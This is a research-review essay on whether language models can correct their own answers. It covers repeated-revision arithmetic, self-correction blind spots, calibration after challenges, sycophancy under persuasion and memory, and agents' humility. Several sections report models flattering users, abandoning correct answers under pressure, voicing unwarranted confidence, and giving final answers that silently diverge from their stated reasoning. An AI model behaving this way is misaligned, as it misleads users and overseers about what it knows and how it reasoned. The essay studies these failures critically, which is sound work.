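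Under these conditions, accuracy rose on nearly every test for their four main models. With the "find problems" wording, three of the four lost between 6 and 12 points on average, so the wording explains much of the damage. But the average gains with neutral prompts were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars. On the common-sense test, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more right answer out of 1,221.

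The temperature explains less, since GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 both lost accuracy when the 2023 researchers tested them at zero temperature. Llama 2's score on school mathematics fell from 62% to 41.5% over two rounds even when the prompt merely asked it to check whether its answer was correct. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point with the same wording. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried five instructions on 11 open models with a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, though least with the neutral one.

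The 2023 paper had also raised the question of why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. Liu and colleagues suggest that a review gives the model room for more reasoning. GPT-3.5 got 75.35% of the common-sense questions right when it answered without explaining itself. Reviewing its answers raised this to 75.92% when it gave its reasons before its verdict, the same score it got by explaining its reasoning the first time. When it gave the verdict first, the review lowered its score to 74.77%. If Liu and colleagues are right, some apparent self-correction is reasoning done after the first answer instead of before it.

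### The arithmetic of repeated revision

The earlier formula gave the effect of a single review. To follow repeated reviews, it helps to change the letters. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before a review, $a$ the chance that a right answer survives it, and $b$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The accuracy afterwards is

$$p'=pa+(1-p)b$$

If the model keeps reviewing its answers and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, accuracy tends to

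$$p^{*}=\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy, and each review keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy after one review is $0.7(0.95)+0.3(0.20)=0.725$, and with further reviews it approaches 80%. If each review instead kept 90% of the right answers and fixed 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy would fall to 66% after one review and approach 50% with more.

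The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If the first model had started at 90%, its first review would have lowered its accuracy to 87.5%, and further reviews would have moved it toward 80%. The same reviewing skill can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations. They call $a$ the confidence level and $b$ the critique score, and write the accuracy after $t$ rounds as

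$$p_t=p^{*}-(a-b)^t\,(p^{*}-p_0)$$

so each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by $a-b$. They tested this on eight models and eight sets of questions by measuring $a$ and $b$ in a single round, predicting the next rounds from them and comparing the predictions with five actual rounds. The curves matched closely. They call the limit an upper bound, which is accurate only for a model that starts below it. They also treat $a$ and $b$ as constant. Their data supported this, although one might expect $b$ to fall once the model has fixed its easiest errors.

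With the answer key, $a=1$ and the limit is 100% as long as $b$ is above zero. The accuracy of the second model in the example, which falls towards 50% when the model works on its own, would rise to 73% after one round and 82% after five, even though the model is no better at fixing errors.

Zhang reports how many answers changed in each direction for several current open models, which is enough to calculate $a$ and $b$. The last column of the table shows the projected result if both stayed constant over many reviews.

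| Model and task | Before | $a$ | $b$ | After one review | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no reading | 85.8% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading | 89.3% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 88.2% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86.1% | 92% |
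| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cause and effect | 66.6% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 77.8% | 92% |

Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy when it revised its answers, even though it could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It was 6.4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But it started with 8.4 right answers for every wrong one, so it spoiled 159 right answers and fixed only 122 wrong ones. Olmo fixed a smaller share of its errors but gained accuracy because it kept nearly all its right answers.

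The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Its first score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, on which GPT-3.5 scored about 76% in 2023. The first prompt may have left the model too little room to work through the problems. If so, the review mainly supplied the missing reasoning.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Zhang's full comparison covers 82 combinations of model and task. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and effect. These counts should not be read as a ranking of the tasks, because the review procedure varied between models, but they show that a model's success on one task does not reliably predict its success on another.

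*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, at zero temperature to find which kinds of task benefit from self-correction. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false", holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the conditions in turn.

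The table below shows the results for two of the models. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The last two columns are calculated from the reported changes.

| Model and task | Before | After | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
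| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% |

On the satisfiability problems, both models kept almost all their right answers and fixed most of the wrong ones. This meets the reliabilist's requirement that a model fix more answers than it spoils, at least for this narrow kind of problem. It also avoids the circularity in the case of Roxanne, who checked her petrol gauge against itself. Checking an answer against the problem's conditions is a different procedure from the search that produced it, so it can expose a mistake that repeating the search might miss.

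On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers that fixing one in eight outweighed the loss. This looks more like answering the questions again than reviewing the answers. DeepSeek V3.1 gained a statistically significant 6.5 points on the same test, but it also abandoned most of its right answers.

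Within BBEH, the gains were larger on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Two language models rated the tasks, so these correlations are suggestive at best. The study also did not compare a review with a majority vote over several fresh answers, a comparison in which the debate method had done poorly in 2023.

Revising too readily can hurt performance even when no answer is strictly wrong. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another guess certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue after about 99% of its reviews, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored higher after reviewing their clues.

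### Detecting, locating and fixing

Self-correction seems to require a model to notice an error, locate it and produce a better answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities separately in three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers and asked the model whether each solution was correct. Li then asked for a corrected solution with and without a hint from the model's own attempt to locate the error.

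| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed the error | Fixed it without a hint | Fixed it with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected. It could do this by solving the problem again without identifying its first solution as wrong, which fits the idea that many corrections are just second attempts. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but could not fix most of them. That figure may overstate its ability to detect errors, because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

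Li describes a paradox in which the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper", meaning that it misunderstood the problem rather than slipped in the arithmetic, so checking the steps again doesn't help. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five of them. The margin of error on that share runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps with those of the other two models. The study also relied on the models to classify their own errors, which is odd when it was testing whether they understand them. In Zhang's results, the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model was far more accurate on school mathematics than Llama 3.1 8B and also fixed a larger share of its errors, so the pattern is not universal.

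Hints lowered the rate of correction for two of the models, perhaps because they pointed to the wrong step. The third, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected five of 30 errors without hints and eight with them, a difference too small to show whether hints helped or hurt. Li nevertheless says that hints hurt all three models.

A separate program can sometimes judge better than the model when a revision is worthwhile. Zhang trained classifiers to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the probabilities the model had given it. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it reviewed every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to review. The first answer therefore seems to carry information about its reliability that the model doesn't use when it reviews everything. However, the classifiers had learned from correct answers, and they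 also made serious mistakes. On cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it reviewed every answer, but stayed at 56.1% when its classifier chose which to review. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the classifiers' test questions were always separate from their training questions.

### Errors that a model would catch in someone else

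People often miss mistakes in their own writing that they would spot in a colleague's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found something similar in 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the model corrected a user who said that one plus one makes three, but when its own reply began with that claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

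Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative drop in accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error and 21% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%, which doesn't mean they failed to correct 64.5% of their errors. The same test was possible on a few commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

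In these cases the model evidently has the knowledge it needs. Tsui blames post-training, in which models learn from polished answers that hardly ever contain a correction. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half of the responses had none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of responses from reasoning models, the median response had 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Further training on just 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3% without any further training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that such remedies do not explain why writing a token should make it harder for a model to detect an error in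 that token.

This test gives "Wait" an unfair advantage because every answer in it is wrong, so a prompt that makes a model doubt itself can only help. In ordinary use, such a prompt could also make the model abandon right answers, as "find problems" did.

The planted errors also make the blind spot look more important than it may be in practice. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models often lack the knowledge to correct the mistakes they make themselves, whereas they have the knowledge to correct a planted error such as "one plus one is three".

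### Planted and natural errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models often stop to check a step in their chain of thought. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as $3+4=6$ into the reasoning of four models to see whether they would recover. Three were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the fourth was Qwen3-4B.

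The R1 models often corrected an error only in the final answer, not in their reasoning. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. In one case, the error carried through the reasoning to a conclusion of 20 dollars, but the final answer was the correct 18. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the mistake in its reasoning.

| Planted errors in | R1 models: corrected in the reasoning | R1 models: hidden recovery | Qwen3-4B: corrected in the reasoning | Qwen3-4B: hidden recovery |
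|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | under 6% | 55–78% | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | not stated | 41–59% | 81.9% | 10.8% |

Phan and colleagues conclude from hidden recoveries that the models detect the error internally without saying so. A hidden recovery could also mean that the model remembered the answer from its training text, or that it ignored its reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Hidden recoveries still occurred on newly written problems, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning, and separately made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hidden recoveries occurred in both cases.

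They then averaged the difference in the models' activations between hidden recoveries and ordinary right answers. Adding this average difference to the activations made the models better at finding errors in other people's solutions, by about five percentage points on one test, and subtracting it made them worse. Adding it also led Qwen3-4B to flag some correct solutions as wrong. On ordinary mathematics problems, the gains in accuracy were mostly small or absent.

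When nobody planted an error, hidden recovery almost disappeared. It occurred in at most 1.9% of problems. That figure includes all the problems on which the reasoning was sound, so a fairer measure counts only those where the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion. By that measure, the models recovered in between 0% and 11% of cases, close to the range that Tsui found for natural errors with quite different models. (Mistakes that a reasoning model notices and fixes before it reaches a conclusion are not in this figure, and they may be much more common.)

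Planted errors can therefore show that a model is able to correct a mistake, but they badly overstate how often it will correct its own. A false sum inserted into otherwise competent reasoning is easier to notice because it conflicts with the rest of the work. A natural mistake is more likely to come from a misunderstanding that also shapes the rest of the reasoning, so the mistake is consistent with the steps around it.

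### Training a model to revise

Developers can train models to revise better. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that has a model practise on its own attempts and rewards the results. On a test of competition mathematics, a second attempt with no feedback raised the trained model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers, with the proportion falling from 15.8% to 1.4%.

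The source of the practice errors mattered. A comparison method trained the model on pairs of wrong and corrected answers, without practice on its own current attempts. That model was nearly as good as SCoRe's at repairing faulty programs it was given, but it was worse at correcting itself than before training. Repairing a supplied error and finding one's own are evidently different skills, as the blind spot also suggests. SCoRe's ability carried over to a second set of programming problems it had not trained on, where its second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than its first.

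Other models learn to check their work without separate training in revision. Phan and colleagues, citing DeepSeek-R1's developers, report that self-verification emerged while reinforcement learning was training the model to reason. This helps explain why the phrase "intrinsic self-correction" fits recent models less well than those of 2023. A reasoning model may have reviewed its work several times before a user sees the first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a later review to find.

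The reward for correct answers provides an outside check during training, but afterwards the model revises new answers without an answer key. A reliabilist can therefore credit it with the ability to correct itself on the kinds of problem where its revisions raise accuracy.

### Explaining an error after the fact

A model that is told the right answer can usually explain fluently where it went wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared such explanations with the models' accuracy. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to a question about happiness. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence, and in most sessions Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation. The youngest student's answer was the most formal, which led several models to attribute it to one of the adults.

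DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. It mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 and opened 108 by thanking the user. When the models saw the texts without any background, it was the least accurate and the most confident. It got 23% of its matches right, compared with a third for random matching, and its confidence was 88%.

The experiment could not test whether admitting the error improved the model's later answers, because each session began afresh, with no earlier explanation in the context. Lee does not claim that the model failed to learn. DeepSeek V4 also had more mistakes to explain than the more accurate models did, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison. It was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, but unlike DeepSeek V4 it rarely sounded as though it understood its errors, mentioning stereotypes in only two of its 114 explanations.

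This is a case study of three texts on one topic, based on word counts rather than a reading of what each explanation meant, so it doesn't show how models behave in general. To test whether a model's explanation helps it correct itself, an experimenter would have to give the model new texts in the same conversation and compare its accuracy with that of a model that learned the right answers but wrote no explanation.

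## What a long exchange with a person does to a model's judgement

In controlled tests, sustained pressure from a person usually makes a language model's answers and confidence less reliable. A model can improve its answers when someone gives it good evidence. There is much weaker support for the idea that conversation brings out a model's own ability to calibrate its confidence or correct itself, and the most direct evidence for it is a single case study.

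### A case study of eight models

*Beyond Correction*, a post on a discussion forum run by the AI company Hugging Face, describes invented citations as creative guesses that the model failed to label as speculation, and argues that a tutor can teach the model to label them. The tutor first tells the model that its creativity is a strength (the "reframe"), then has it look for errors among its own citations (the "audit"), and then asks what policy it will follow from now on. To see whether the lesson lasts, the tutor starts a new conversation on another topic.

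The case study reports that models learned only if the tutor first made them feel safe about making mistakes, a condition it calls "epistemic safety". Its abstract mentions eight models, but the results cover four.

| Model | What the tutor did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reframe and instruction, no audit | 50–75% of citations accurate in a new conversation |
| C | Reframe, audit, policy | 100% accurate in a new conversation |
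| D | Asked for an audit without the reframe, then showed the model a paper on C's policy | Began checking its citations without a further request |

Models A and B are the control group, but they were given the reassuring reframe too, so comparing them with Model C tests the effect of the audit, not of the reassurance. Only Model D went without reassurance at first. It replied that it had used up its tool quota and couldn't verify the citations, which the tutor interpreted as shame. But the reply may simply have been true, since a model without its search tool can't check citations however much it is reassured.

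The treatments also went to different models, which may explain the differences in results. The case study doesn't report how many citations it counted, how accurate each model was beforehand, or whether the scorer knew which treatment the model had received. The number of citations could be very small. If the final test had four, a model that gets each one right 75% of the time would still score 100% in about a third of such tests.

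The claim that the change was permanent is the hardest to accept. Because the weights stay fixed, only something like a memory feature or a reminder in the prompt could have carried the lesson into a new conversation. Otherwise, Model C would have done just as well there without the lesson. The tutor could have checked this by giving the same task to an untaught copy. A simpler explanation may be that Model C searched for the references, since it had promised to list only those that retrieval had confirmed. If so, the correction was externally guided.

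The case study calls Model D's behaviour "Self-Initiated Calibration", but the context already contained the tutor's original request for an audit and an example of another model's policy. A model that continues this pattern is doing ordinary in-context learning. The case study also does not report whether Model D marked the right citations, which calibration would require.

At most, the case study shows that a tutor got some models to label doubtful references and suggests that the order and tone of requests may matter. This is plausible, because telling a model to "find problems" with its answers made it abandon more correct ones than a neutral request did, so a reassuring request might well have some effect too. Testing this would require many conversations with each model, half of them without the reassurance.

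### Whose knowledge improves the answers

Even with better records, a rise in accuracy during a conversation would not show that the model had learned to correct itself. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and changes 60% of its answers when challenged, right and wrong alike. Suppose also, generously, that every wrong answer it changes becomes right.

If the user challenges only the 30 wrong answers out of 100, the model fixes 18 and its accuracy rises from 70% to 88%. If the user challenges all 100, the model makes the same 18 corrections but also abandons 42 right answers, and its accuracy falls to 46%. The model behaves the same way in both conversations, so the gain in the first comes from the user, who knew which answers to challenge.

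Most users fall in between. A user who challenges 80% of the model's errors and 20% of its right answers would raise its accuracy to about 76%, while one who challenges half of each would lower it to 58%. So the same model can seem to respond well to correction when a specialist uses it and to give up right answers too easily when a beginner does.

To deserve credit for self-correction, a model has to yield more often when a challenge is sound than when it is not. If the user challenges every answer, accuracy improves only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. The same condition applies to unaided review, although here the model can also draw on what the user says. A model that is right 70% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it abandons its right ones. If it corrects 60% of its errors, it can abandon at most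 about 26% of its right answers before accuracy falls.

Feedback about results avoids the problem of selective challenges because it covers successes as well as failures. When Barkan and colleagues offered programming contracts in a controlled setting, this feedback raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's profits, mainly by making it more cautious rather than better at telling which jobs it could do.

### Confidence after a challenge

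A model that changes its mind under pressure could still be calibrated if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested this with ECE@T, the expected calibration error of only the answers a model gives at turn $T$ of a conversation. Scoring each turn separately matters because a model that is underconfident at first and overconfident after a challenge could look well calibrated if both turns were pooled.

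Researchers asked three small open models questions from three collections (trivia, science and real search queries), then sent a message meant to persuade the model to change its answer. The table shows the calibration error of the models' stated confidence before and after that message.

| Model | Trivia | Science | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 42% | 15% → 32% | 42% → 51% |
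| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% → 58% | 20% → 35% | 34% → 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% → 31% | 15% → 20% | 48% → 47% |

The error rose in eight of the nine comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also measured Llama's confidence from token probabilities, and by that measure the error rose by 10 to 20 points. The model changed answers from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right, and its confidence often rose when it did so. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence increased, it went from a right answer to a wrong one.

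The messages were meant to persuade, so patient questioning might do less harm. But they are a fair test of how a model's confidence changes when an ordinary user insists on a mistaken view. The models tested have at most nine billion weights, so we don't know how much better the largest models would do.

To reduce the error, the researchers trained a small separate network to estimate each answer's chance of being right from the model's internal activity, without changing the model. On trivia, this cut Llama's error after the challenge to 2.3%. The Brier score over the whole set of answers improved much less, from 0.222 with token probabilities to 0.200. That suggests the network mostly learned how far accuracy falls after a challenge, and only a little about which answers had gone wrong. The improvement came from training on graded answers, since the conversation alone made calibration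 worse.

### Repetition, debate and familiarity

*Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) tests whether models change their answers when a false claim is repeated without even an apparent reason to believe it. According to the Financial Express, the researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them to models up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100. After 50 repetitions in the same chat, it accepted 18. In 34 of 100 sequences, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again.

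Other models did much better. Rates of agreement with the false statements ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were more likely to accept claims about obscure subjects. Kelley lists the seven models in *Study*, the University of Arizona's announcement of the work, and all of them are now old. So repetition alone is probably a minor danger for current models, at least on simple facts.

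In new conversations, the researchers also showed some models their own earlier mistaken agreements, and four of the models corrected every one. This fits the point about fixed weights, since the drift was in the original conversation and disappeared with it. The result is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the researchers showed the models only responses already identified as mistaken, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

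Arguments seem to change models' answers more than repetition does. In an early study of this, *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues used persuasive conversations about facts that the models stated correctly when simply asked. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested both misleading and corrective persuasion over several turns. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o got only 27.3% right on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Tan and colleagues also report more sycophancy in newer open models than in older ones.

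In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate questions without an agreed answer: 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with a risky request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When one model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, the figure was 72.7%.

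These numbers measure changes of stance, but a person who changed her mind about a dilemma after ten rounds of argument might be showing open-mindedness. The models were also arguing with another language model, not a person. Still, GPT-5 may give a user a very different answer to such a question at the end of a long discussion than it would have given at the start. Geng and colleagues found that the models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in their choice of tool or action kept growing.

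A conversation can affect a model's judgement even when it isn't about the question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, at an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either these conversations or a profile that a model had written from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

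| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect didn't depend on the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that another model had written. GPT-5.1's results show that the problem isn't inevitable. But two weeks of ordinary use made none of the models reliably more candid, and memory can carry this kind of influence into every later conversation.

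### Deference and useful updating

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to post-training, in which people reward answers they like. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this explanation overemphasizes the user's role. They argue that a model is revising its answer in response to new text both when it adopts a user's mistake and when it accepts a correction from a textbook. In their view, the model errs by giving the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

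How much weight a claim deserves depends on how reliable both parties are. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on a question with two options, and a person who is right 70% of the time on such questions disagrees. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the model's answer as

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx1.7$$

or a probability of about 63%. The model should keep its answer and become less confident. If the person is right 95% of the time, the probability drops to about 17% and the model should switch. So responding well to a challenge takes some calibration. An overconfident model will resist good corrections, and an underconfident one will accept bad ones.

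Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as an ideal, because nobody knows these figures exactly in a real conversation. They also judge a revision by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, it is reasonable for a model to change its answer because of a rare misprint in a good textbook, but not because of a user's guess that happens to be right.

#### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

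The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They used MMLU-Pro questions that the models had already answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, and they varied the source it was attributed to. The models followed a user's unsupported opinion more often than an unnamed friend's, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

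In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model that agrees in order to please the user should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The models followed the user's mistake about equally often in both conditions, and separate checks showed that they had understood who would see the answer. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, but post-training could still be a cause, since training on people's approval could instil a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

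#### Stubborn or discerning

The comparison between the two Claude models shows why a low sycophancy score can mislead. On half of the test questions, a model had first answered wrongly and the added sentence gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But when a source that the prompt described as trustworthy took the same position, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

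Each model was therefore between 1.2 and 1.3 times as likely to follow the trustworthy source as to follow the user. Opus 5 was harder to sway overall but, on this measure, hardly more discerning. Instructing models to be less agreeable had a similar effect. The more an intervention reduced a model's deference to users, the more it also tended to reduce its response to reliable sources, with correlations of 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for two small open ones.

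#### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, Shapira and colleagues altered the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated for every weight $w$ how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$ on those responses, which would make them less likely:

$$\Delta\ell\approx-w\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}$$

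The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one in ten million. When a user objected to an answer, Llama then gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, and Qwen gave in 14.8% of the time, down from 38.1%. Zeroing random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Scores on most general tests stayed close to the originals, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

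They had selected the weights without using any examples of reliable sources or correct suggestions. The table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Right answer, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
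| Wrong answer, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Wrong answer, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the influence of a user's wrong answer by about 35% and that of a reliable source's correction by about 53%, so it weakened the desirable behaviour more than the undesirable one. The result was better in Qwen, where the reductions were about 42% and 25%.

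The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also on the sycophancy list. Selecting the sycophancy weights again with different examples reproduced 70% of the list in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while a selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1%. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it is only partial, so it might be possible to train a model to defer less to bare assertions without making it ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues describe this as an open goal.

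#### Arguments without content

Some of the test messages were worded like arguments but gave no reasons. For example, one said that "the relevant principle" supported another answer, without saying which principle. Llama deferred to these messages 89.7% of the time. A small model can evidently learn to discount a user's preference much more easily than it can learn to recognise an empty argument. An instruction to consider whether the user's claims were correct cut Llama's deference from 57.7% to 4.3% when users merely said which answer they wanted, but only to 79.2% when they gave empty arguments. The instruction also cut Llama's accuracy on trivia from 62.4% to 37.2%.

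The altered models were somewhat less positive about poems but more positive about mathematical work, and they were not consistently more willing to criticise users' conduct. Excessive praise and bad personal advice may therefore have a different cause from deference about facts, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Humility on request

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. They examined what an agent does when the evidence it finds conflicts with what it already believed or with other evidence. They call an agent humble if it notices the conflict, tries to resolve it and, if it can't, tells the user that the answer is uncertain.

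Agents often noticed a conflict but didn't admit uncertainty. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 was very good at recognising conflicts on a set of difficult web searches, but its wrong final answers often expressed no doubt. Across the agents and tasks, higher accuracy went with fewer admissions of uncertainty in wrong answers.

The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, the share of wrong answers in which GPT-5 admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, and for Claude Code it rose from 13.9% to 60.8%. This bears on the case study's claim that instruction alone is not enough, since a few lines produced a large change without any reassurance or audit. (The instruction stayed in the prompt for every task, so the models did not have to remember it.)

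The admissions came with a drop in GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions, from 30.1% to 23.2%. The measure also counts only wrong answers, so an agent that expressed doubt about everything would score 100%. To show that a model doubts its wrong answers more than its correct ones, a test has to count the caveats on correct answers too.

### An experiment that could settle the claim

Most of these studies score the answer that the questioner disputed, where it is hardest to separate the questioner's knowledge from the model's judgement. A better test would measure how the model answers later questions that nobody has challenged.

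1. The model answers a set of questions and states its confidence in each answer. For every question, researchers have already written a sound argument for the right answer, an unsound argument for a plausible wrong one, and a neutral request such as "What are your grounds?" The two arguments match in length and tone.
2. Software picks one of the three messages at random, whatever the model answered, and asks for a final answer and confidence. Random choice means that the mere arrival of a message says nothing about whether the first answer was right.
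3. The model answers fresh questions in the same conversation, with no follow-up messages.
4. The researchers open a new conversation, with memory switched off, and ask further questions of the same difficulty.

The second step shows whether the model yields more often to good arguments than to bad ones. To distinguish a 60% rate from a 45% rate, the researchers would need about 170 questions for each kind of argument, far more than a tutor is likely to ask a model by hand.

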